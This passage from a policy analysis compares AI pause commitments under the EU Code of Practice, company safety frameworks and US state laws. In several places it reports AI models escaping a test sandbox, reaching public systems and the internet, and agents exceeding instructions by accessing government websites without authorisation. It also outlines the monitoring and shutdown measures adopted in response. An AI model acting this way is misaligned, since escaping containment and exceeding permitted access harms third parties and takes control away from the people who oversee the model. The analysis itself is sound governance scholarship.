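Lawyers have questioned whether the Act reaches that far. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts disagree on how the AI Office can use its powers over a model that its developer is still testing. Gori describes the Act as product legislation, built around concepts such as placing on the market. These concepts fit an escape poorly, because a company that loses control of a model has not supplied it to anyone. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations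 on the Act, believes that the Office has the powers it needs. But he described the power to restrict or recall models as applying to those "placed on the EU market".

According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a report the Act required about an incident in May, when models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public collection of software packages. If so, the Commission believes that at least the duty to report serious incidents can apply to an accident during testing.

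It might also be able to avoid the dispute over unreleased models. If a model was already on the EU market when the incident happened, or staff in the EU were using it for ordinary work, Article 2(8) would give the company much less protection. The level of protection could differ between OpenAI and Anthropic, and even between incidents at the same company.

Article 2(8) does not exclude testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory or simulation. Applying it to a test that reached real systems by mistake would stretch its meaning.

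Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggests checking whether the companies have kept their commitments under the Code. Pandit wants regulators to clarify which mitigations they could require, and mentions restricting internet access until a company has dealt with the safety problems. This would be more useful than a market restriction, which a company can respond to by shutting the model down and switching to another.

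### What a decision would settle

Opening proceedings would show only that the Commission thinks it has a case. A finding that a company had infringed Article 55 through its handling of an unreleased model would establish, unless the Court of Justice overturned it, that the words "development" and "use" in Measure 4.2 are backed by a legal duty. A signatory that found an unacceptable risk during training and carried on regardless could then be fined, even if it never released the model.

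Such a finding would not establish when a company has to stop training. The theory Bloomberg reported concerns poor risk assessment. A company that overlooked a risk never determined that the risk was unacceptable, so its case would not address what Measure 4.2 requires after that determination.

If the Commission dropped the matter because of Article 2(8), or the Court ruled for the companies on that ground, the clause would in practice apply only to releases, and perhaps to internal use in the EU. Signatories would still have promised to manage risks during development, but one that broke this promise would face little more than embarrassment and closer scrutiny of its next launch. The Act would offer little protection against the theft or escape of a new model in training.

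The inquiries could also end without settling the status of new models in training. The Commission might accept commitments from the companies, or it might rely on the fact that a model was already on the market. The second outcome would be the easiest to defend in court.

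## How developers' own pause promises compare

If the Commission cannot enforce the withholding clause during training, the decision to stop a dangerous training run rests mainly with the developer. Several developers' voluntary safety policies include a pause clause, which sets out when they would stop or delay development or release. Some of these clauses cover training more clearly than Measure 4.2 does. But a company can rewrite its own clause, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

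### The policies of four companies

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July, which was still the latest version listed on a page Anthropic (2026) updated on 2 December. OpenAI's pause clause is in its Preparedness Framework, whose second version came out in April 2025. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is at version 3.1, dated 17 April. Meta has not signed the Code, but its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is at version 2, also from April 2026.

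| Company | Trigger | Response | How firm it is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | It has a model that can automate AI research, and either a clear lead or rivals that can all show strong safety | Delays development and deployment as needed | A promise in those two cases; in others, it would "strongly consider" pausing |
| OpenAI | A model reaches the "Critical" capability threshold | Pauses development while it works out further safeguards | A promise |
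| Google DeepMind | A model reaches a capability level that could bring severe risks | Mitigates the risks under plans it prepared earlier | An aim |
| Meta | A model reaches the critical risk threshold and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | Applies a list of measures | A promise to apply the measures |

Under most of these triggers, the company continues until it finds that a model has reached a dangerous level, whereas Measure 4.2 requires a signatory to have a favourable finding before it proceeds. If tests of a model's biological capabilities are inconclusive, a company following only its own policy could decide that nothing has triggered a pause.

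Anthropic's promise for when it has a clear lead is closer to Measure 4.2. Anthropic must then delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, which inconclusive tests would be unlikely to provide.

OpenAI's clause is the most direct of the four. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes it as a commitment to pause development of a model once it reaches the Critical threshold. OpenAI did not fully carry this commitment over into the Frontier Governance Framework, its document for the EU and California. The framework's risk processes apply to released models and to some models used internally, where the concern is that a model might get around oversight. Measure 4.2 also covers development, so on this point OpenAI's voluntary policy is closer to the Code than its compliance document.

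In version 1.1 of its *Frontier AI Framework*, Meta promised to "stop development" of a model that had reached the critical threshold and could not be made safe. The equivalent sentence in version 2 refers only to measures listed in a table. Those measures could include stopping development, so Meta may not have abandoned the promise, but it is less prominent.

Meta also made its threshold easier to reach. Under version 1.1, Meta asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic scenario. Under version 2, it asks whether the model would "substantially contribute". The old wording implicitly exempted a model that helped someone build a weapon if a rival's model would help just as much.

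Google DeepMind says little about pausing in the summary of its Frontier Safety Framework on its page *Frontier safety*. It commits to checking for dangerous capability levels throughout a model's lifecycle and to preparing plans for mitigating severe risks when a model reaches one. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the latest version, welcomed a higher security standard that covers insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. But it found the new governance section thin and the framework still dependent on the company's internal judgement.

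### Who decides, and who can change the rules

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment can go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission. OpenAI's leadership decides after receiving recommendations from an internal Safety Advisory Group. Neither company's process nor the Code requires anyone outside the company to agree.

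Anthropic also says its staff can anonymously report suspected breaches of its policy, and that the company must investigate, correct any breach it confirms and update its board every quarter. If a confirmed breach involves a material safety risk, Anthropic must tell the board promptly and may tell the public. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its decisions were sound.

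The consequences of a breach are therefore mostly internal, apart from damage to Anthropic's reputation and any penalty under state laws that punish developers for breaking their own frameworks. Anthropic can also change the policy instead of breaching it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect, so the public may get no advance notice.

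### Anthropic's 2026 revision

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, divided models and their safeguards into AI Safety Levels. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy's central commitment, to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. The commitment did not depend on what competitors were doing.

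Later versions kept the basic rule. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, allowed the company to deploy or even store a model only if it was well short of the next capability threshold or already had the stronger safeguards.

Anthropic (2026) dropped the general commitment in version 3.0 of its policy, released on 24 February. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry-wide measures are more demanding, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them alone.

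#### What is left of the promise

The remaining commitments to delay concern models that Anthropic calls "highly capable". A model qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also qualifies if the speed of AI progress has doubled or Anthropic expects it to, automated research is a plausible cause, and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

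If Anthropic has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have such a model, it must delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, even if the risk has not fallen. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it must delay until its own protections match theirs.

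Neither promise applies when a careless competitor is close behind Anthropic, because Anthropic then has no clear lead and not all its competitors have strong safety measures. A pause would put Anthropic at the greatest disadvantage in this situation. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing anyway, but it has not promised to.

Neither promise covers a model that cannot automate AI research but is dangerous in some other way. For a model that could help people with basic training make biological weapons, Anthropic commits to keeping its existing protections, including its classifiers and controls on who may bypass them. It expects these to be enough but does not guarantee it. If they were not, Measure 4.2 would require a delay, but Anthropic's policy would not.

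#### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' replies

Anthropic describes the change as a response to a collective action problem. If careful developers paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace of development, the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research on the best models, and the world could end up less safe. According to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

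This argument has some force against a promise to pause for as long as it takes, whatever anyone else does, but less against a short delay. A company that holds a model back for six weeks to fix its safeguards probably won't lose its place at the frontier, and the old policy required a pause only until the safeguards were ready. The argument is stronger if nobody knows how to build the safeguards, because the pause could last years.

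Critics objected mainly that people had relied on the promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reported that many outsiders who follow the company closely believed it had broken its commitments. Some concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. A commenter on the LessWrong edition of the essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to a mast, as Odysseus was bound so that he could not steer towards the Sirens.

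That essay, also posted on the Effective Altruism Forum as *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, defends the revision from inside the company. It points out that Anthropic had always been able to change the policy, and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. It also concedes that people could easily have thought the policy was a binding promise.

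Anthropic did not breach the policy by revising it, because it used the policy's own amendment procedure. But the critics' complaint is about what the company led people to believe, and the amendment clause does not resolve that complaint if employees were describing the policy as binding. Anthropic dropped the promise in anticipation of a situation in which it pauses and others race ahead, which it acknowledges had not yet arisen.

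Because Anthropic acted early, it is less likely to have changed its rules to release a particular model. The new policy also requires more openness in some respects. In its Risk Reports, published every three to six months, Anthropic must acknowledge when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if it thinks the model adds little to the risk from other companies' models.

In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it can still pause whenever it considers a pause appropriate, because some readers had thought the new policy might rule out other pauses. The clarification does not commit the company to pausing.

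### Clauses that depend on competitors

OpenAI has a more explicit competitor exception. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework allows it to adjust its required safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce it publicly. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

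Anthropic's policy lets the company justify going ahead partly by "marginal risk", the argument that its models add relatively little to the danger from other developers' models. If the industry-wide risk is high and this argument plays a major role, the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report. Anthropic must also explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The policy does not list safeguards that the company may drop.

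#### Whether a signatory could use one

Measure 4.2 has no exception that allows a signatory to release a model with unacceptable risks when a competitor has done the same. It is less clear whether a competitor's release can make the signatory's own risks acceptable.

In an example with invented numbers, a company sets itself a rule that a new model may add at most one percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophic cyberattack. With weak safeguards the model would add three points, so the company plans to use strong ones. Then a competitor publishes the weights of an equally capable model. Most attackers who would have used the company's model now have an alternative, so the company estimates that its own model would add only half a point even with weak safeguards.

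By that measure, weak safeguards are now acceptable, even though the public is in more danger than before. The AI Office could object that the competitor's release does not make the company's own model safer, but the chapter does not settle the point. The Office tolerates marginal-risk clauses in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, which suggests that it does not reject this measure outright.

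A signatory that takes this route still has to meet the rest of the Code. Its Framework would have to include the method before the company applied it to the model. Its Model Report would have to explain why the competitor's model is an adequate substitute for attackers, which is hard to show without testing that model. If the model runs only on the competitor's servers, the competitor could add a filter or withdraw it at any time. The estimate would then return to three points, so the signatory should list such a change among the conditions under which its justification fails.

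Two companies could also each weaken their safeguards by citing the other's model. Each can claim that attackers would otherwise use the other's model, so both estimates of added risk stay small while attackers gain two poorly protected models. OpenAI's last condition prevents this if both companies follow it, since each must stay more protective than the other. The AI Office could reasonably ask for the same condition as one of its "appropriate safeguards".

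Anthropic's collective-action argument would be much harder to use under the Code. At best, it shows that the world is better off with a careful company at the frontier, which is an argument about benefits and not evidence that a model's risks are small. Anthropic must explain in each Risk Report whether the benefits justify the risks, so it could in principle conclude that a model was dangerous but worth releasing. The Code's drafters dropped a similar option after the first draft, so a signatory that reached the same conclusion today would have to withhold the model.

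A signatory's voluntary policy can be less strict than its Framework as long as the company also follows the Framework, so Anthropic does not breach the Code merely by having this policy. The company says it will use separate documents to address regulatory requirements that exceed or differ from the policy.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. According to SmarterX's *OpenAI pauses frontier AI training*, the company stopped reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which models learn by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer while it carried out smaller runs and tests. Fortune reported that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety.

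Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, an isolated environment for running models. There was also early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI told reporters that its models' breach of Hugging Face in July had made work on its new safeguards more urgent, but that the safeguards were not a direct reaction to the breach. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment".

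It is less clear whether the Preparedness Framework required the pause. Fortune reported that OpenAI had determined that Astra presented a Critical risk, which would have triggered the clause. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, says the company's earlier assessment found that Astra *might* reach that level, and that the company had since gathered enough evidence to conclude that it did. OpenAI's account is probably more reliable on this point. If it is right, OpenAI paused slightly before the framework required it to.

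Astra reached OpenAI's Critical threshold, which meant it could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards and continued towards a release. The written clause thus works like the second and third steps of Measure 4.2, which allow time to add mitigations and reassess before continuing.

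During the August pause, OpenAI expanded its monitoring to alert staff within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour by a model. It expected this to use about 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored. It also said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were theoretical. That may be a good reason to rewrite it, but OpenAI announced changes to its pause rule just as one of its models seemed about to trigger the rule. A signatory that changed its Framework in this way would have to explain the change to the AI Office.

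#### The September pause

The second pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. Beaumont (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, that OpenAI had also disclosed that its AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation.

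OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". This condition is much looser than Measure 4.2, which requires a signatory to make its determination by criteria it has already written down. OpenAI was aware of the gap, and in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, it argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It described full safety cases, the kind of evidence-based argument that aviation companies use, as an aspiration and said it was still working on a framework. It resumed training three days later, so it probably relied on its own judgement rather than a finished written standard.

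OpenAI did make concrete changes, which are easier to check than its confidence. Frontier training now runs without a live internet connection. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), training stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, and OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order.

The pause clause does not explain this stop very well, because it applies when a model becomes capable enough, while the reasons OpenAI gave in September were about what its models had done and where they had got to. A company with a detailed list of capability thresholds may still need to halt for a reason that is not on the list. Measure 4.2 is broader because it also requires signatories to consider loss of control, regardless of a model's score on a cyber test.

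OpenAI also held back the release of GPT-6.1 Astra during the pause. The company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", because it had become more persistent at completing tasks and OpenAI had to weigh that against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. Holding back the release looks much more like a decision under Measure 4.2 than the training pauses do. But OpenAI did not say what the bar was, and Beaumont mentions neither the Code nor a specific threshold.

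### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic saw no need to follow OpenAI in August. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the company cited a 186-page risk report and argued that a pause was unnecessary as long as its existing measures held.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had pushed back the training of its next-generation model by at least six weeks and might extend the delay if safety and security had not improved enough by January. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company wanted the time to make the model's weights harder to steal and to improve its alignment, meaning how well it follows its users' intentions and human values. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

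Press accounts differ on what Anthropic delayed. Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes a six-week delay to a release, while Nolan and ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) say the delay is to training. The confusion seems to come from Amodei's mention of other recent delays. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, and had limited its staff's use of a frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring.

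Together, these steps cover development, release and internal use, the same three areas as Measure 4.2. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presents Anthropic's actions as voluntary first steps towards a law he wants. He still considers a general pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He adds that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely, but he does not specify what would lead it to that conclusion.

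Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Amodei proposes a legal minimum of perhaps 60 to 90 days. Unlike most pause clauses, a fixed wait applies even if no one has found the model dangerous, so a company under pressure has less room to argue that the rule does not apply.

Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. This suggests that a short pause will not always lower a developer's share price, but one morning's trading in a company listed for less than two weeks is weak evidence of what pauses cost.

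These delays are evidence against the claim that a company will pause only if it has promised to. They are much weaker evidence that a company would pause when it mattered most, because a company near the front of the field can tolerate a six-week delay, and Anthropic chose the date, length and conditions itself.

### What a signature adds to a promise

A company that signs the Code gives up some of its freedom to change its commitments. Anthropic's board could remove the old pause commitment by approving a new version of the policy, but no signatory can delete Measure 4.2. A signatory can leave the Code, but its duties under Article 55 would remain.

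Signing the Code also gives the company a supervisor, the AI Office. When OpenAI decided that GPT-6.1 Astra fell short, it did not have to explain to the public how it reached that decision. A signatory that decides a model is good enough for the EU market must justify that decision to the AI Office. A company that breaks a voluntary promise mainly risks embarrassment, whereas a signatory also risks a fine if it has infringed Article 55.

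Supervision is strongest for releases, but the pauses of 2026 mostly concerned training. If OpenAI had resumed training on 1 October without adding safeguards, it would have broken its public promise and probably its commitment under Measure 4.2. But the Commission might have been unable to fine it before the models were released. While new models are in training, the voluntary clauses may still restrict developers more than the Code does.

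Signing also leaves the company's own threshold largely unchanged. OpenAI decides what counts as Critical, and Anthropic decides what counts as a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Either company can include similar judgements in its acceptance criteria if it can justify them. A signatory with a cautious voluntary policy will probably write cautious criteria, and the Code then makes that caution harder to abandon, but a signatory that would never have paused voluntarily can write criteria that its models are unlikely to fail.

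## What US state laws say about halting

Under the Code and their own policies, developers largely decide how much risk is acceptable. A deployment prohibition, a statutory ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of serious harm, would leave that decision to a court. The legislatures of California and New York each passed one. California's governor vetoed the bill, and New York repealed its ban in a deal with its governor. The laws that California, New York and Illinois have since enacted mainly regulate what developers publish, and none requires a developer to withhold a model because it is dangerous.

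### California's vetoed ban

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, if the computing power cost over $100 million. A developer could not release such a model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The bill listed four kinds of critical harm:

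- Mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if the model carried out the attacks or gave precise instructions for them.
- The same scale of harm from a model that acted with limited human oversight, if its conduct would be a crime involving at least gross negligence had a person done it.
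- Other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

Harm did not count if the model only supplied information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere.

The ban also covered the developer's own use of the model, except for training it, evaluating it or complying with the law. A company could not have let its own engineers use a dangerous coding agent, for example. The exception covered work on the model itself, so using one model to build its successor would probably have been banned too. SB 1047 was therefore clearer than the EU AI Act on internal use.

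The bill allowed developers to train dangerous models, but before training began they had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training run and every copy of the model they controlled. Each developer had to describe in detail, in a written safety protocol, when it would carry out a full shutdown. The developer chose those conditions, much as it would have under the first two drafts of the Code. It then had to follow the protocol as written, and the attorney general could sue if it did not. The shutdown duty did not cover copies outside the developer's control, such as downloaded weights, so the only real protection for an openly released model was the ban on releasing it in the first place.

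The attorney general could have sought a civil penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30% for later ones. For a model trained with $200 million of computing power, the maximums would have been $20 million and $60 million. These penalties would have applied only if the violation caused harm or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The attorney general could also have asked for an injunction, which would probably have mattered more because a court could have used it to stop a launch.

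Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, mainly because of the models it covered. Newsom's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) argues that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used the model in a high-risk setting. The message does not discuss the release ban, so the veto is weak evidence that Newsom opposed the ban.

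An earlier version of the bill required "reasonable assurance", which it said did not mean full or practical certainty. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill*, opponents often claimed that developers would have to guarantee that no possible use of a model could cause catastrophic harm. Legislators later replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", and Brookings thinks the misrepresentation probably contributed to the change.

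The original phrase was closer to Measure 4.2, because a developer would have needed positive reasons to think its model was safe enough. Reasonable care is a standard of conduct, so a developer can meet it while still unsure whether its model is safe.

### New York's ban and its repeal

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, passed in June 2025 with a shorter version of the same rule. It barred large developers from deploying a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable ...". As in California, the ban covered most internal use, because the act defined deployment to include any use except training, development, evaluation or legal compliance. The act did not require a shutdown capability.

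New York's definition of critical harm was narrower than the one in California's SB 1047. It required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm also had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model that acted without meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. An attack in which human hackers used a model's instructions to take down a power grid would probably not have counted, whereas SB 1047 explicitly covered precise instructions for such attacks.

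When another person inflicted the harm, the developer was responsible only if its activities were a substantial factor in causing it, the other person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable, and better design, security or safety procedures could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. The attorney general could seek up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, as well as an injunction.

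City & State New York (2025) reported that Governor Kathy Hochul opened negotiations over the act with a proposal almost identical to SB 53, the law California adopted after the SB 1047 veto. Legislators at first refused to weaken the act that much, and eventually won some changes to her proposal. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York’s AI safety and transparency bill* reports that technology lobbying groups had also resisted the act.

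Hochul signed the original June text on 19 December 2025, on the condition that legislators amend it the following year. The amendment passed its second chamber on 11 March 2026 and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment repealed the entire June text, including the ban. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) concludes that the amended act, like California's law, focuses on transparency and reporting instead of restricting deployment.

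The June text was to take effect on the 90th day after it became law, which was 19 March 2026 if the count began with Hochul's signature. New York's ban may therefore have been formally in force for eight days, until the amendment replaced it and moved the start date to 1 January 2027.

### Other bills in Illinois

The *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act*, an Illinois House bill, would have required a public risk assessment at least every 90 days and an outside audit every year, with civil penalties for violations.

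The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a Senate bill introduced in February, would have exempted a developer from liability for critical harms it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, as long as it published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer with a suitable protocol could have met those conditions by agreeing to be bound by the safety and security requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, which covers codes of practice. The Code's withholding clause could thus have become part of a developer's legal protection in Illinois.

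That liability shield would have helped safety by giving developers another reason to sign the Code, but it would have hurt safety by removing the threat of lawsuits over careless releases, which is a reason to hold back a dangerous model. SB 315, which Illinois enacted in July 2026, requires audits and contains no such shield.

### Backstop or vague standard

A deployment ban is most useful against a company that is open about taking a large risk. Suppose a developer publishes a report estimating a 5% chance that its new model will help someone cause a catastrophe, then launches the model anyway because its own framework allows that much risk. The developer has complied with any law that requires it only to disclose the risk and follow its framework. If the law also banned deployment in such cases, the attorney general could argue in court that no reasonable developer would take that risk,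 even after disclosing it.

Critics usually object that the meaning of "unreasonable" is unclear. Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* notes that the original act defined critical harm but left the meaning of unreasonable risk to later regulation or litigation. A developer would have to decide before launch whether a risk was unreasonable, but a judge might review that decision only after an attack, when the danger seemed obvious. Cautious companies might hold back useful models, and a small developer that cannot afford a long court case would have more to fear than a large one.

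Courts already apply reasonableness standards to doctors, drivers and manufacturers, so vagueness alone is not a strong reason to reject the ban. The bills also limited the use of hindsight. SB 1047 listed factors for judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, including how its protocol compared with those of other developers of similarly powerful models. New York's rule on harm caused by other people depended on what the developer could have foreseen.

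But the objection is stronger for AI than for driving, because courts have very little experience of what a careful AI developer does. Detailed regulations could have helped, and the amended RAISE Act lets a state office write them, but the same amendment removed the ban that most needed them.

Newsom also wanted regulation to rest on empirical evidence about AI systems. According to a later California State Assembly committee analysis, if capabilities advance suddenly while lawmakers wait for that evidence, society could be unprepared, or it could be too late to mitigate the risk. This is a good argument for a ban that applies before any harm has occurred, but it doesn't establish how much evidence of danger a judge should require.

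A ban would also have been hard to enforce in time. New York's June text let the attorney general see a developer's safety protocol on request, but did not require the developer to submit test results before launch. Under SB 1047, a developer could submit its statement of compliance up to 30 days after first using or releasing the model. Like the AI Office, the attorney general might have learned of a problem only once the model was public, when an injunction would have come too late for published weights.

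On balance, the ban would have been a reasonable backstop for extreme cases, though it would have guided developers poorly in borderline ones. Its supporters did not need it to settle borderline cases, because both bills also required safety protocols. But a prosecutor could still have brought such a case, and neither bill offered developers a safe harbour, a set of steps that would guarantee they had complied.

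### What the enacted laws require before release

California's law has been in force since 1 January 2026. New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027, but Illinois's framework and audit duties start a year later. All three apply to frontier models, which they define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and put most of their duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

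The laws also define catastrophic risk in the same way, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

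#### California

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to publish a frontier AI framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and applies safeguards. It must also cover how the developer reviews its assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company.

By the time it releases a model, the developer must publish a transparency report that summarises its assessment of catastrophic risk. The developer does not have to conclude that the risk is acceptable or delay release until someone has read the report. It also sends the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

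SB 53 contains no order to halt and no duty to prepare for a shutdown. A California Legislature analysis described the bill as much narrower than SB 1047 and its approach as "very light-touch".

#### New York

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law, in relation to transparency* (2026) closely follows California's law. It requires the developer's framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic, which gives the attorney general slightly more basis for challenging a framework that lacks substance.

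The act's one prohibition bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. The statement identifies the company, its owners and its contacts. It does not cover how dangerous the model is, so a developer that has filed and paid may proceed even with a very dangerous model.

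The new regulator, an office in the Department of Financial Services, can adopt rules to implement the act and consider additional reporting requirements. Reinstating the deployment ban would probably exceed that power, because the legislature had just repealed the ban.

#### Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, requires the same kind of framework, transparency report and disclosure statement. From 2028, it also requires an annual audit by an outside firm with no financial interest in the developer. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with its duties, which include following its own framework. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

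Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls the Illinois act's audit mandate the first of its kind in the United States. An auditor can expose a developer's failure to keep its commitments but cannot stop it from releasing a model. The law firm Akerman compares the act to securities law because the act requires disclosure without empowering Illinois to judge which models are good or bad.

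### When a developer breaks its own framework

A company's pause clause can still have legal force under these laws, because each state can penalise large developers that fail to comply with their own frameworks. If a framework commits the company to withholding a model until certain safeguards are ready, and the company releases it anyway, the attorney general can sue. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation in California. In New York and Illinois, it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

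Whether a launch breaks the law can depend on what the developer promised in its framework, even when the danger to the public is the same. For example, two developers might launch equally dangerous models after 500 hours of safeguard testing. The first had promised not to release such a model until testers had spent 1,000 hours failing to break its safeguards, so it has broken the law. The second, which had promised only to "consider" a delay, probably has not.

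These laws therefore give companies a reason to write weak pause clauses. A lawyer advising the first developer would suggest replacing "will not" with "may decide not to", or moving the promise from the company's statutory framework to another document. The state could then no longer enforce the promise, and the public would lose a clear statement of what the company intends.

A developer could realistically move a promise out of its California framework and into another document. OpenAI's pause clause is in its Preparedness Framework, which is separate from its California framework, though this does not show that OpenAI separated the two to avoid penalties. Before a California court could penalise OpenAI for breaking the clause, it would have to decide whether the Preparedness Framework counts as part of the California framework.

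OpenAI's California framework rules out deploying a model with unacceptable remaining risk. The published version does not define "acceptable", so the attorney general would have difficulty proving a breach unless OpenAI's own records showed that it had judged the risk unacceptable and deployed the model anyway.

The laws set some limits on how vague a company can be. A company can be liable for publishing a framework that omits a required topic. All three laws also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever the developer makes them. A company that advertised a firm pause policy while planning to ignore it could be liable even if the policy was outside its framework. However, this prohibition exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so it would rarely apply to a company that meant its promise and later changed its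 mind.

SB 1047 dealt with vagueness more directly by requiring a developer's protocol to state its requirements objectively and in enough detail for an outsider to check easily whether the developer had followed them. SB 53 has no equivalent. Adding SB 1047's requirement to the current laws would remove much of the advantage of a vague clause without bringing back the ban.

#### Changing the framework first

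A developer can also avoid a breach by amending its framework before it does something the old version would prohibit. All three laws allow 30 days to publish a material change and the reasons for it. A company could weaken a clause that requires it to pause on Monday, launch a model on Tuesday and publish the new clause four weeks later.

The attorney general could reply that the company must comply with its published framework, so the old clause applies until the company publishes the new one. That is the better reading, because otherwise the public could never know which rules bound a developer. But this rule isn't explicit in any of the laws, and a company would still be free to publish the change an hour before the launch.

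#### How strong the incentive is

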